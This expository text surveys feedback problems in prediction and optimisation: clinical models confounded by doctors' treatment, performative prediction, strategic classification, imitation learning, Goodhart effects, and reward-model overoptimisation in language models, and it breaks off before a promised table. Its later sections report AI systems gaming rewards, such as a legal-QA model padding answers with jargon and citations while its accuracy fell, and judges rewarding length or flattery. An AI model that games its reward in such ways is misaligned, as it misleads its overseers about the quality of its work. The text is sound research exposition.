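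The careless resident and the careful resident who tosses a coin have equally uncomfortable houses and nearly equally informative records. The coin is still the better choice because its tosses are unrelated to the oven, while the careless resident's apparent slips may be responses to the oven.

Switching between two controllers avoids adding a signal, but both must keep the output within acceptable limits. Gustavsson and colleagues suggest that switching can be easier when an added signal would leave little margin for error, because two acceptable controllers may be simpler to find than one close to the best.

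A central bank could also toss a coin at each meeting to decide whether to add or subtract a quarter of a percentage point from its interest rate. This would give economists an excellent instrument, but it would hurt borrowers and workers. Surprises that happen anyway don't require such an experiment, but they are small and few, and researchers have to argue that each one was unrelated to the economy, which random assignment would guarantee.

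## Prediction models trained where people already act on the risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to send home, by predicting each patient's probability of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

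### Doctors as the controller

The causal graph has the same shape as the one for the cooled house:

*asthma → death*

*asthma → intensive care → death*

Here the doctors are the controller, the risk of death is the controlled variable, asthma is a disturbance that raises it, and intensive care is the control action. The doctors more than offset the disturbance, like the resident who used 1.1 degrees of cooling for each extra degree outside and whose house was coolest on the hottest days. Unlike the resident, they had no reference value, because they wanted the risk as low as possible.

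Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they stay at home and 8% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die under their usual treatment. A model trained on records from hospitals that send asthmatics to intensive care predicts 8% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. Both predictions are correct as long as doctors treat patients as usual. But a hospital that sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk will send home the asthmatics, and 20% of them will die. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in those records went to intensive care too.

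Caruana (2022) noted in slides for a talk that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which needs to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for the simpler logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have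 survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate kind of readable model to records of 14,199 patients. It showed each feature's contribution as a graph that an expert could inspect and redraw. Asthma still appeared to lower the risk, as did a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with these conditions had received earlier or more aggressive care.

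They suggested deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. In the example above, deleting the term would give an asthmatic the same predicted risk as a similar patient without asthma, perhaps 11%, still far below 20%. Redrawing it correctly requires an estimate of how many asthmatics would die at home, and the records contain almost no asthmatics who stayed home.

### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

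Doctors' decisions can also enter a model as inputs. In the pneumonia data, patients without a blood urea nitrogen test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. The missing test is informative only because it reflects what a doctor has already noticed.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) that this matters most for systems meant to warn doctors early. They cite an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, about the level of chance. The model seems to have been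 detecting the doctors' response more than the disease.

An updated version did much better. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics or a relevant test. Each model's dependence on doctors' actions therefore needs to be measured separately. The measurement is imperfect, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because excluding later predictions also changes which patients the evaluation covers, and a doctor may be suspicious for hours before ordering anything.

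### When the prediction guides treatment

Once doctors follow a model, its predictions help cause the outcome. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can then harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

One example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit most.

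To put numbers on this, take 100 patients of each kind, and suppose radiotherapy does not change survival for those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, yet the model ranks patients more accurately than before because its use has widened the gap between the two groups.

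van Amsterdam and colleagues derive exact conditions for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the new rule treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. The mix of patients stays the same. If treatment makes the predicted outcome at least as likely in both groups, the AUC cannot fall. If treatment makes that outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC falls. The rule does harm when it takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a harmful one. None of these conditions mentions how accurate the model was on the original data, so a high AUC before deployment offers no protection.

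In this setting, only one group's treatment changes. A rising AUC means the groups' outcomes have moved apart, so either the group with the better prognosis has improved or the other has got worse. We can tell which group changed if we know the old policy.

| Whom the new rule treats | Whom doctors treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
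| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would therefore discard some that save lives. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Real policies are rarely this simple. Van Amsterdam and colleagues have not extended the result to features with many values or to doctors who already treated some patients and not others.

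Another common check is calibration, meaning that, for example, 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail this check, because it predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model in their setting stays calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect on the outcome. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which is too strong when the treatment has side effects. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, the model would have stayed calibrated and those patients would have avoided the side effects.

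### Retraining on the results

When a model's predictions stop matching the outcomes, the usual response is to retrain it on newer data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can make the harm permanent. In its hypothetical case, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients do not get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may since have improved enough to save some such patients, but the hospital has no data that would show this because it does not give them the treatment.

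The opposite happens when doctors respond to a warning by preventing the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and steroids to the patients it flags, their blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. Similarly, in the cooled house, the weather seemed to matter less the better the resident controlled the temperature. A model retrained on these records would learn that the flagged patients are safe, much as the pneumonia models did with asthmatics. If doctors then stopped treating these patients, they would be in danger again.

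*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would slow the feedback loop, but it requires a record of which outcomes were influenced and leaves less data to learn from.

### Measuring whether a model helps

Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign hospitals, wards or doctors to work with or without the model. Comparing patients' outcomes between the two groups measures the effect of using it. Such trials take years, and a hospital may update its model several times before the trial ends.

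*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier trial of one model to calculate upper and lower limits on the effect of another that nobody has tried. It assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that staff rely more on models that have performed well for similar patients. Trial data can contradict but not prove these assumptions. In a simulation, the limits were tighter than those from an earlier method. The new method requires that the prediction does not change the true answer, so it suits diagnosis better than forecasts of survival.

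Another option is to predict each patient's outcome under each treatment they might receive. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) gives practical methods for doing this repeatedly when many treatments are available. Without randomised data, such models work only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Predictions can be wrong if, for example, a doctor chose a treatment partly because the patient looked frail but did not write that down.

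Ordinary prediction models are still useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object that it is "overstated and misleading" to call any non-causal model futile or even harmful, since such models aim to estimate a probability and not the effect of changing a risk factor. A probability is enough for an insurer, or for a hospital planning how many beds it needs. It can also be enough to guide treatment when the people at highest risk benefit most, as doctors expect with cholesterol-lowering drugs. That use still requires evidence that benefit rises with risk, which it did not do for radiotherapy in the example above.

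### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general problem its name. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Each model then produces its own data, and its performative risk is its average error on the data that arise when people use it. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of success:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this one produces. Retraining leaves it unchanged.
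- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. For a single type of applicant, a simple version is

*actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate*

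The bank starts by predicting 10%, the default rate at its lowest interest charge. It raises the interest to match, and 15% of customers default. It retrains the model to predict 15%, raises the interest again, and 17.5% default. Each round halves the gap to 20%, where prediction and outcome agree. At 20% the model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but twice as many customers default as would at the lowest charge.

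The optimal model is different, and not necessarily better for customers. The table compares this bank with one where 40% of customers default even at the lowest charge. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0.

| Default rate at the lowest charge | Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error |
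|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stable | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 10% | Optimal | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 40% | Stable | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 40% | Optimal | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Outcomes are easiest to predict when nearly everyone does the same thing. The model with the lowest error keeps defaults rare at the first bank, but drives almost everyone into default at the second. If the second bank predicted 0% and charged accordingly, only 40% would default, but the error would be 0.40, the highest of any prediction. Neither stability nor optimality measures whether the outcomes are good, so a bank that wants fewer defaults has to make that its objective.

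Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is suitably curved and the data do not change too sharply in response to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. If the conditions fail, retraining may never converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that it can even converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

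Later work gives more reason not to treat accuracy as a sign of success. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes yet make predictions computationally indistinguishable from them, meaning that no practical test can separate the two. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the subject as a new name for Goodhart's law. One difference is that Goodhart described a relation that collapses when people use it, while the stable model's predictions in the bank example become true because the bank uses them.

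### Applicants who respond to the score

People may also change their behaviour to get a better prediction. Strategic classification is the design of models for this situation. Much of the early work treated every such change as cheating. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement, which changes the outcome the model is meant to predict, from gaming, which changes only the prediction.

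Consider an employer hiring programmers. The employer wants skill, and knows how much each applicant has practised and how much code each has contributed to public projects. Suppose that practice causes skill and skill causes contributions:

*practice → skill → contributions*

skill = practice + other influences

contributions = skill + other influences

Practice and both sets of other influences are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The best prediction of skill is then half of practice plus half of contributions. Applicants can practise, which takes 100 hours per unit and also leads to more contributions, or pad their record with trivial contributions, which takes 20 hours per unit and doesn't improve their skill. The employer can check how much applicants have practised.

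| What the score uses | Error variance on past applicants | Cheapest way to gain one point | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 40 hours of padding | None |
| Contributions only | 0.67 | 30 hours of padding | None |
| Practice only | 1.00 | 100 hours of practice | One unit higher |

Only the least accurate score makes applicants more skilled. Contributions predict skill better than practice does because they also reflect talent and every other influence on skill, but increasing them directly does not change skill.

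A score does not have to use only causal features to encourage real improvement. If convincing fake contributions took 150 hours per unit, the quickest way to gain a point on the contributions-only score would be 150 hours of practice, which would raise skill by 1.5 units. Miller and colleagues give a similar example, in which a score based entirely on a non-causal feature leads people to improve because of the effort needed to change each feature. The employer therefore needs to know both the causal graph and how much effort each change takes.

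Contributions may also cause skill, rather than the reverse. If people learn by writing public code, rewarding contributions is a good idea. Past data may fit either causal direction equally well.

Miller and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable. Their proof assumes a tool that, for any outcome, either designs a score that leads people to improve it or correctly reports that no such score exists. To find out whether A causes B or B causes A, one could request a score that improves B when people can change only A. The tool will find one if A causes B and report failure if B causes A. One request for each link would reveal the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, so anyone who can always design good incentives can also solve a problem that generally can't be solved from observational data alone.

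The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. Miller and colleagues show that this holds for a broad class of systems, but they assume faithfulness, which control can violate. They also stress that experiments can supply the causal knowledge, so theirs is not an impossibility result.

A feature may not fit neatly into either category. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people often change a feature only indirectly, through things that nobody observes. For example, an applicant's coding-test score can rise because they studied or because a friend supplied the answers. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes research that starts from people's goals, as here, from performative prediction, which usually assumes only that the data respond smoothly to the model. That assumption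 requires less knowledge of people, but it can't distinguish applicants who studied from those who cheated.

### Copying a driver

In imitation learning, a model learns to perform a task by copying an expert's actions. The expert is often a controller, such as a driver, and the records then include effects of the expert's own control actions. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on:

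*pedestrian → braking → dashboard light*

This mistake adds very little to the training error because braking lasts for a while. Suppose the records contain ten readings a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds. The rule "brake if the light was on at the last reading" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it matches the driver's action in 598 of every 600 readings. A car that follows the rule never starts to brake, because the light stays off until something else presses the pedal.

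de Haan and colleagues tested for this problem in five simulated tasks. Two were control problems, getting a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop, and three were Atari video games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but let one version also see the expert's previous action, in the games as a small number on the screen. Both versions predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When they performed the tasks themselves, the version with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In *Pong*, it was better at predicting the expert and worse at playing.

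They also cite a driving study by Wang and colleagues, in which the extra information was the car's own recent path. The model given this path predicted held-out driving more accurately than the model without it, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

De Haan and colleagues propose identifying the causes by experiment. They train a single network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off, so that each subset represents a different hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. To estimate which inputs help, they have the network perform the task with various subsets and regress its scores on the inputs it used. Alternatively, they can ask the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses disagree. They ruled out the PC algorithm because it assumes faithfulness.

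On the hill and hopping tasks, the method identified the correct inputs and recovered most of the lost performance within a few tens of attempts. In two of the three games, it matched a comparable network that had never seen the extra number. Asking the expert did not work in the games. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant details. Performance dropped when de Haan and colleagues scrambled the hill task's inputs so that each mixed the two.

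Switching off the dashboard light is safe because the light does not affect whether the driver should brake. Removing asthma from the pneumonia model would not fix it, because asthma does affect the risk of death.

A weakness of these experiments is that the researchers added the misleading input themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed the more natural case in which a model infers the expert's last action from a series of past observations, and its method needs no trial runs during training. More recently, *GABRIL* (2025) recorded where people look while they perform a task and trained the model to attend to the same places, which also improved an earlier method when the two were combined. Gaze is useful evidence of what a person is responding to, but drivers also look at their dashboards, so it can still lead a model to attend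 to a misleading input.

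## Optimising a learned reward or other proxy

A hiring score can lose much of its correlation with skill even if no applicant responds to it. Suppose an applicant's score is their skill plus luck, where skill and luck are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score is the proxy and skill is the goal. Because skill and luck vary equally, applicants who score 4 have an average skill of 2 and average luck of 2. Across all applicants, score and skill have a correlation of 0.71. The correlation drops if the employer looks only at the highest scorers:

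| Applicants | Average score | Average skill | Correlation of score and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.22 |

No cause has changed, and at any given score, skill still has a standard deviation of 0.71. But the scores of the top 1% have a standard deviation of only 0.44, compared with 1.41 for everyone, so within that group score explains much less of the variation in skill. This is the regressional Goodhart effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable for any inexact metric.

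The employer still gains by selecting, since at every level an extra point on the score goes with half a point of skill. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because the goal keeps rising while the correlation shrinks towards zero. They proved that the correlation vanishes whenever goal and error are jointly normal, even if they are related to each other. In such a model, optimising a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never lowers the goal. If optimising such a proxy does make things worse, something other than normally distributed noise must be responsible.

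### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors may have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Normal distributions have light tails. Fewer than 1% of the values that lie 4 standard deviations above the average also lie 5 above it, so a very high total usually comes from moderately large amounts of both skill and luck. If luck is heavy-tailed, a very high total more likely comes from one huge stroke of luck.

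Suppose skill is normal as before, but the chance that luck exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. One applicant in a thousand then has luck above 10, while only about one in 10²³ has skill above 10. Average skill is about 1.1 among applicants who score above 4, 0.3 among those who score above 10, and 0.03 among those who score above 100. A moderate cutoff therefore raises the average skill of the applicants selected, but a very high cutoff is hardly better than picking at random.

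Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this happens whenever the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error instead has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the goal rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that when errors follow a power law, as in the example, and have a heavier tail than the goal, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

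A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay that grew into the paper, objected that "catastrophic" is a strong word for a result that leaves the goal where it started. Its authors replied that they were alluding to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that alignment training with no benefit would be a bad outcome for an AI developer.

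Readers also doubted that error and goal are independent in practice, and the discussion includes a counterexample. In it, luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, but affects only applicants whose skill is between −1 and 1. Everyone else's score equals their skill. The score is more accurate than if luck affected everybody, and the errors have light tails. Yet almost everyone who scores above 5 is a lucky applicant of ordinary skill, because skill above 5 is much rarer than enough luck to lift an ordinary applicant's score above 5. If luck had affected the best applicants too, raising the threshold would have kept raising average skill.

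If the error depends on the goal, optimising the proxy can even push the goal to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting a high proxy selects a low goal. In their example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Predicting the effect on the goal therefore requires knowing how the error is related to the goal, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

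### How developers train and use a reward model

Developers of language models depend on a proxy of this kind when they train a model to give answers that people like. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so they learn one from examples. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. After many such comparisons, the developers train a reward model, usually another language model that outputs a single number, to give the preferred answers higher scores. In the standard version,

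probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a lead of 2 points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time.

The developers then look for answers with high scores. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the probabilities with which a model chooses its answers or actions its policy. They often measure how far optimisation has moved the policy by its KL divergence from the original. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it is

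log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

The reward model was trained on human comparisons of answers from the original policy, so it may be wrong about answers that policy rarely produced. To keep the new policy close to the original, developers commonly lower the reward by a penalty based on the KL divergence between the two policies.

Kwa and colleagues proved that such a penalty may not help if the reward has a heavy tail. With the 1/x³ distribution, one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. A policy that gave such an answer once in every thousand attempts would raise its average score by about 1,000, even though the other 999 answers would be no better than before. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.03, less than the 0.19 from choosing the better of two answers.

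Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in practice. When they used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts by a small Llama model, the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13. Reward models' errors therefore probably have light tails too, although Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may differ.

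### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring how much damage a reward model's errors do normally requires many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They defined its score as the true reward, the usual name for the goal in this field. They generated 100,000 comparisons with it and used up to 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each small model and checked the results with the large one.

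The small model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward, measured from its starting level:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then successfully tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinite slope.

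The true reward peaks where its slope is zero, and further optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that d. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It would return to its starting level at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times that d.

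Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

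Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the small model's score instead.

They attributed the fall in true reward mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, in which optimisation reaches cases unlike those where the proxy was found to track the true reward. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in the comparisons, at lengths where adding more doesn't help. Regressional effects alone could not explain the fall, because with normally distributed noise the true reward would have kept rising, but more slowly than the proxy.

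The large reward model only approximates what people want, and human judges sometimes prefer an answer that merely looks right. The experiment measures the damage from the gap between two models, so it leaves out any damage from the gap between the large model and what people want.

### Newer models and other kinds of reward

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the true reward, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest true reward.

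That peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M). If the peak gain were proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so those data could hardly distinguish it from √(log M).

Aouad and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for the square root of the logarithm. They modelled optimisation as choosing among answers whose quality is normally distributed, using a limited number of comparisons. The gain cannot exceed

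σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, moving further from the original policy cannot help without more comparisons, so they recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with log M. Their experiments reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

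Developers can also use rewards that don't come directly from human comparisons. In rubric-based training, a language model marks each answer against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model this way on medical questions and tested it on a different medical benchmark. The true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. With science questions, the true score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

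*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, systematic bias and noise. The bias may raise scores for long answers, flattery, or claims within an answer that it is correct. Training cannot easily exploit noise, because it differs from answer to answer, but a policy can learn to exploit a bias consistently.

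Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a severe case in a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. Of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had got right before, and only 4 right that it had got wrong, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also contained more citations and much more legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. During training, the correlation between proxy reward and correctness stayed near zero and was often negative.

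Optimising a prompt instead of a model can cause the same problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an example in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0% on a measure of how well its explanations matched reference explanations. The model had learned to imitate the wording of the reference explanations and was no better at identifying defects.

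Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that adjust the language model directly from human comparisons and found that performance still deteriorated at high KL divergence. The survey also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score did better than others on validation tests. Their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers optimised a policy against them.

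A reward model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor predictor of how well it withstands optimisation. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best answers matters most, because a successful policy will mainly produce those. How the model is trained also matters. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained proxies to imitate a stronger model that graded answers. Proxies that learned only its numerical scores failed within 200 steps of optimisation in every round, while those that also learned its written comments were more robust.

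Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer 5 points too high. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Optimising other proxies can reduce quality from the start, or reduce it at first and improve it later.

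### Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition of reward hacking

If a designer rewarded a system for doing the opposite of what they wanted, the result would be bad, but few people would call it reward hacking. The reward must have looked reasonable to begin with. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make this precise by measuring everything against a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before optimisation. Their definition has two parts:

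- A reward is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation with the true reward under the reference policy.
- *Reward hacking* occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

One of their examples is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The true reward is a short total journey time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Cars optimised for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

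In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that only one kind, the trick answer, has.

| Answer | Share under the original policy | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
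| Trick | 2% | 0.2 | 0.52 |

Under the original policy, score and quality have a correlation of 0.82, because trick answers are rare and the proxy ranks the other two correctly. If we then optimise the score with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(b × score) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A weaker penalty gives a larger b and so more optimisation pressure.

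| Pressure (b) | Share of trick answers | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Correlation of score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 17.7 | 7% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 23% | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| 100 | 69% | 0.51 | 0.39 | −1.00 |

Each answer's score and quality are the same in every row, and only the frequencies change. At first, good answers replace fair ones and quality improves. Once few fair answers remain, trick answers mainly replace good ones. Quality peaks exactly where the correlation reaches zero, because for policies of this form, the rate at which average quality changes with b equals the covariance of score and quality under the current policy.

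The correlation of 0.82 therefore predicts only the effect of the first small step. At b = 50 the policy is well past the peak, but its average quality is still above 0.64, so it is not yet hacking its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whereas the policy at b = 100 is.

### A bound on the damage

A correlation under the reference policy does provide some protection if the new policy stays close enough. Let r be that correlation, and measure both rewards in their standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

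true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old probability, averaged over outcomes drawn from the new policy, minus 1.

This holds because, in these units, the proxy is the sum of r times the true reward and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. Changing the policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ². If the proxy has risen by more than the remainder could account for, the true reward must have risen too.

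In the example, a policy that always gives the good answer has a χ² of 1.04 and a proxy gain of 0.96 standard deviations, of which the remainder could account for at most 0.58. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46, and the actual gain is 0.99. A policy that always gives the trick answer has a larger proxy gain, 1.40. But its χ² is 49, so the remainder could account for a gain of up to 3.97, and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

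This result suggests penalising χ² instead of KL divergence, because the χ² penalty is much larger for rare tricks. If an outcome becomes 10,000 times more likely, its contribution to the KL average is 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, while its contribution to χ² is about 10,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing both the actions that two policies choose and the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step chose similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar eventually moved far outside the healthy range.

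They tested both changes in five simulated tasks. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

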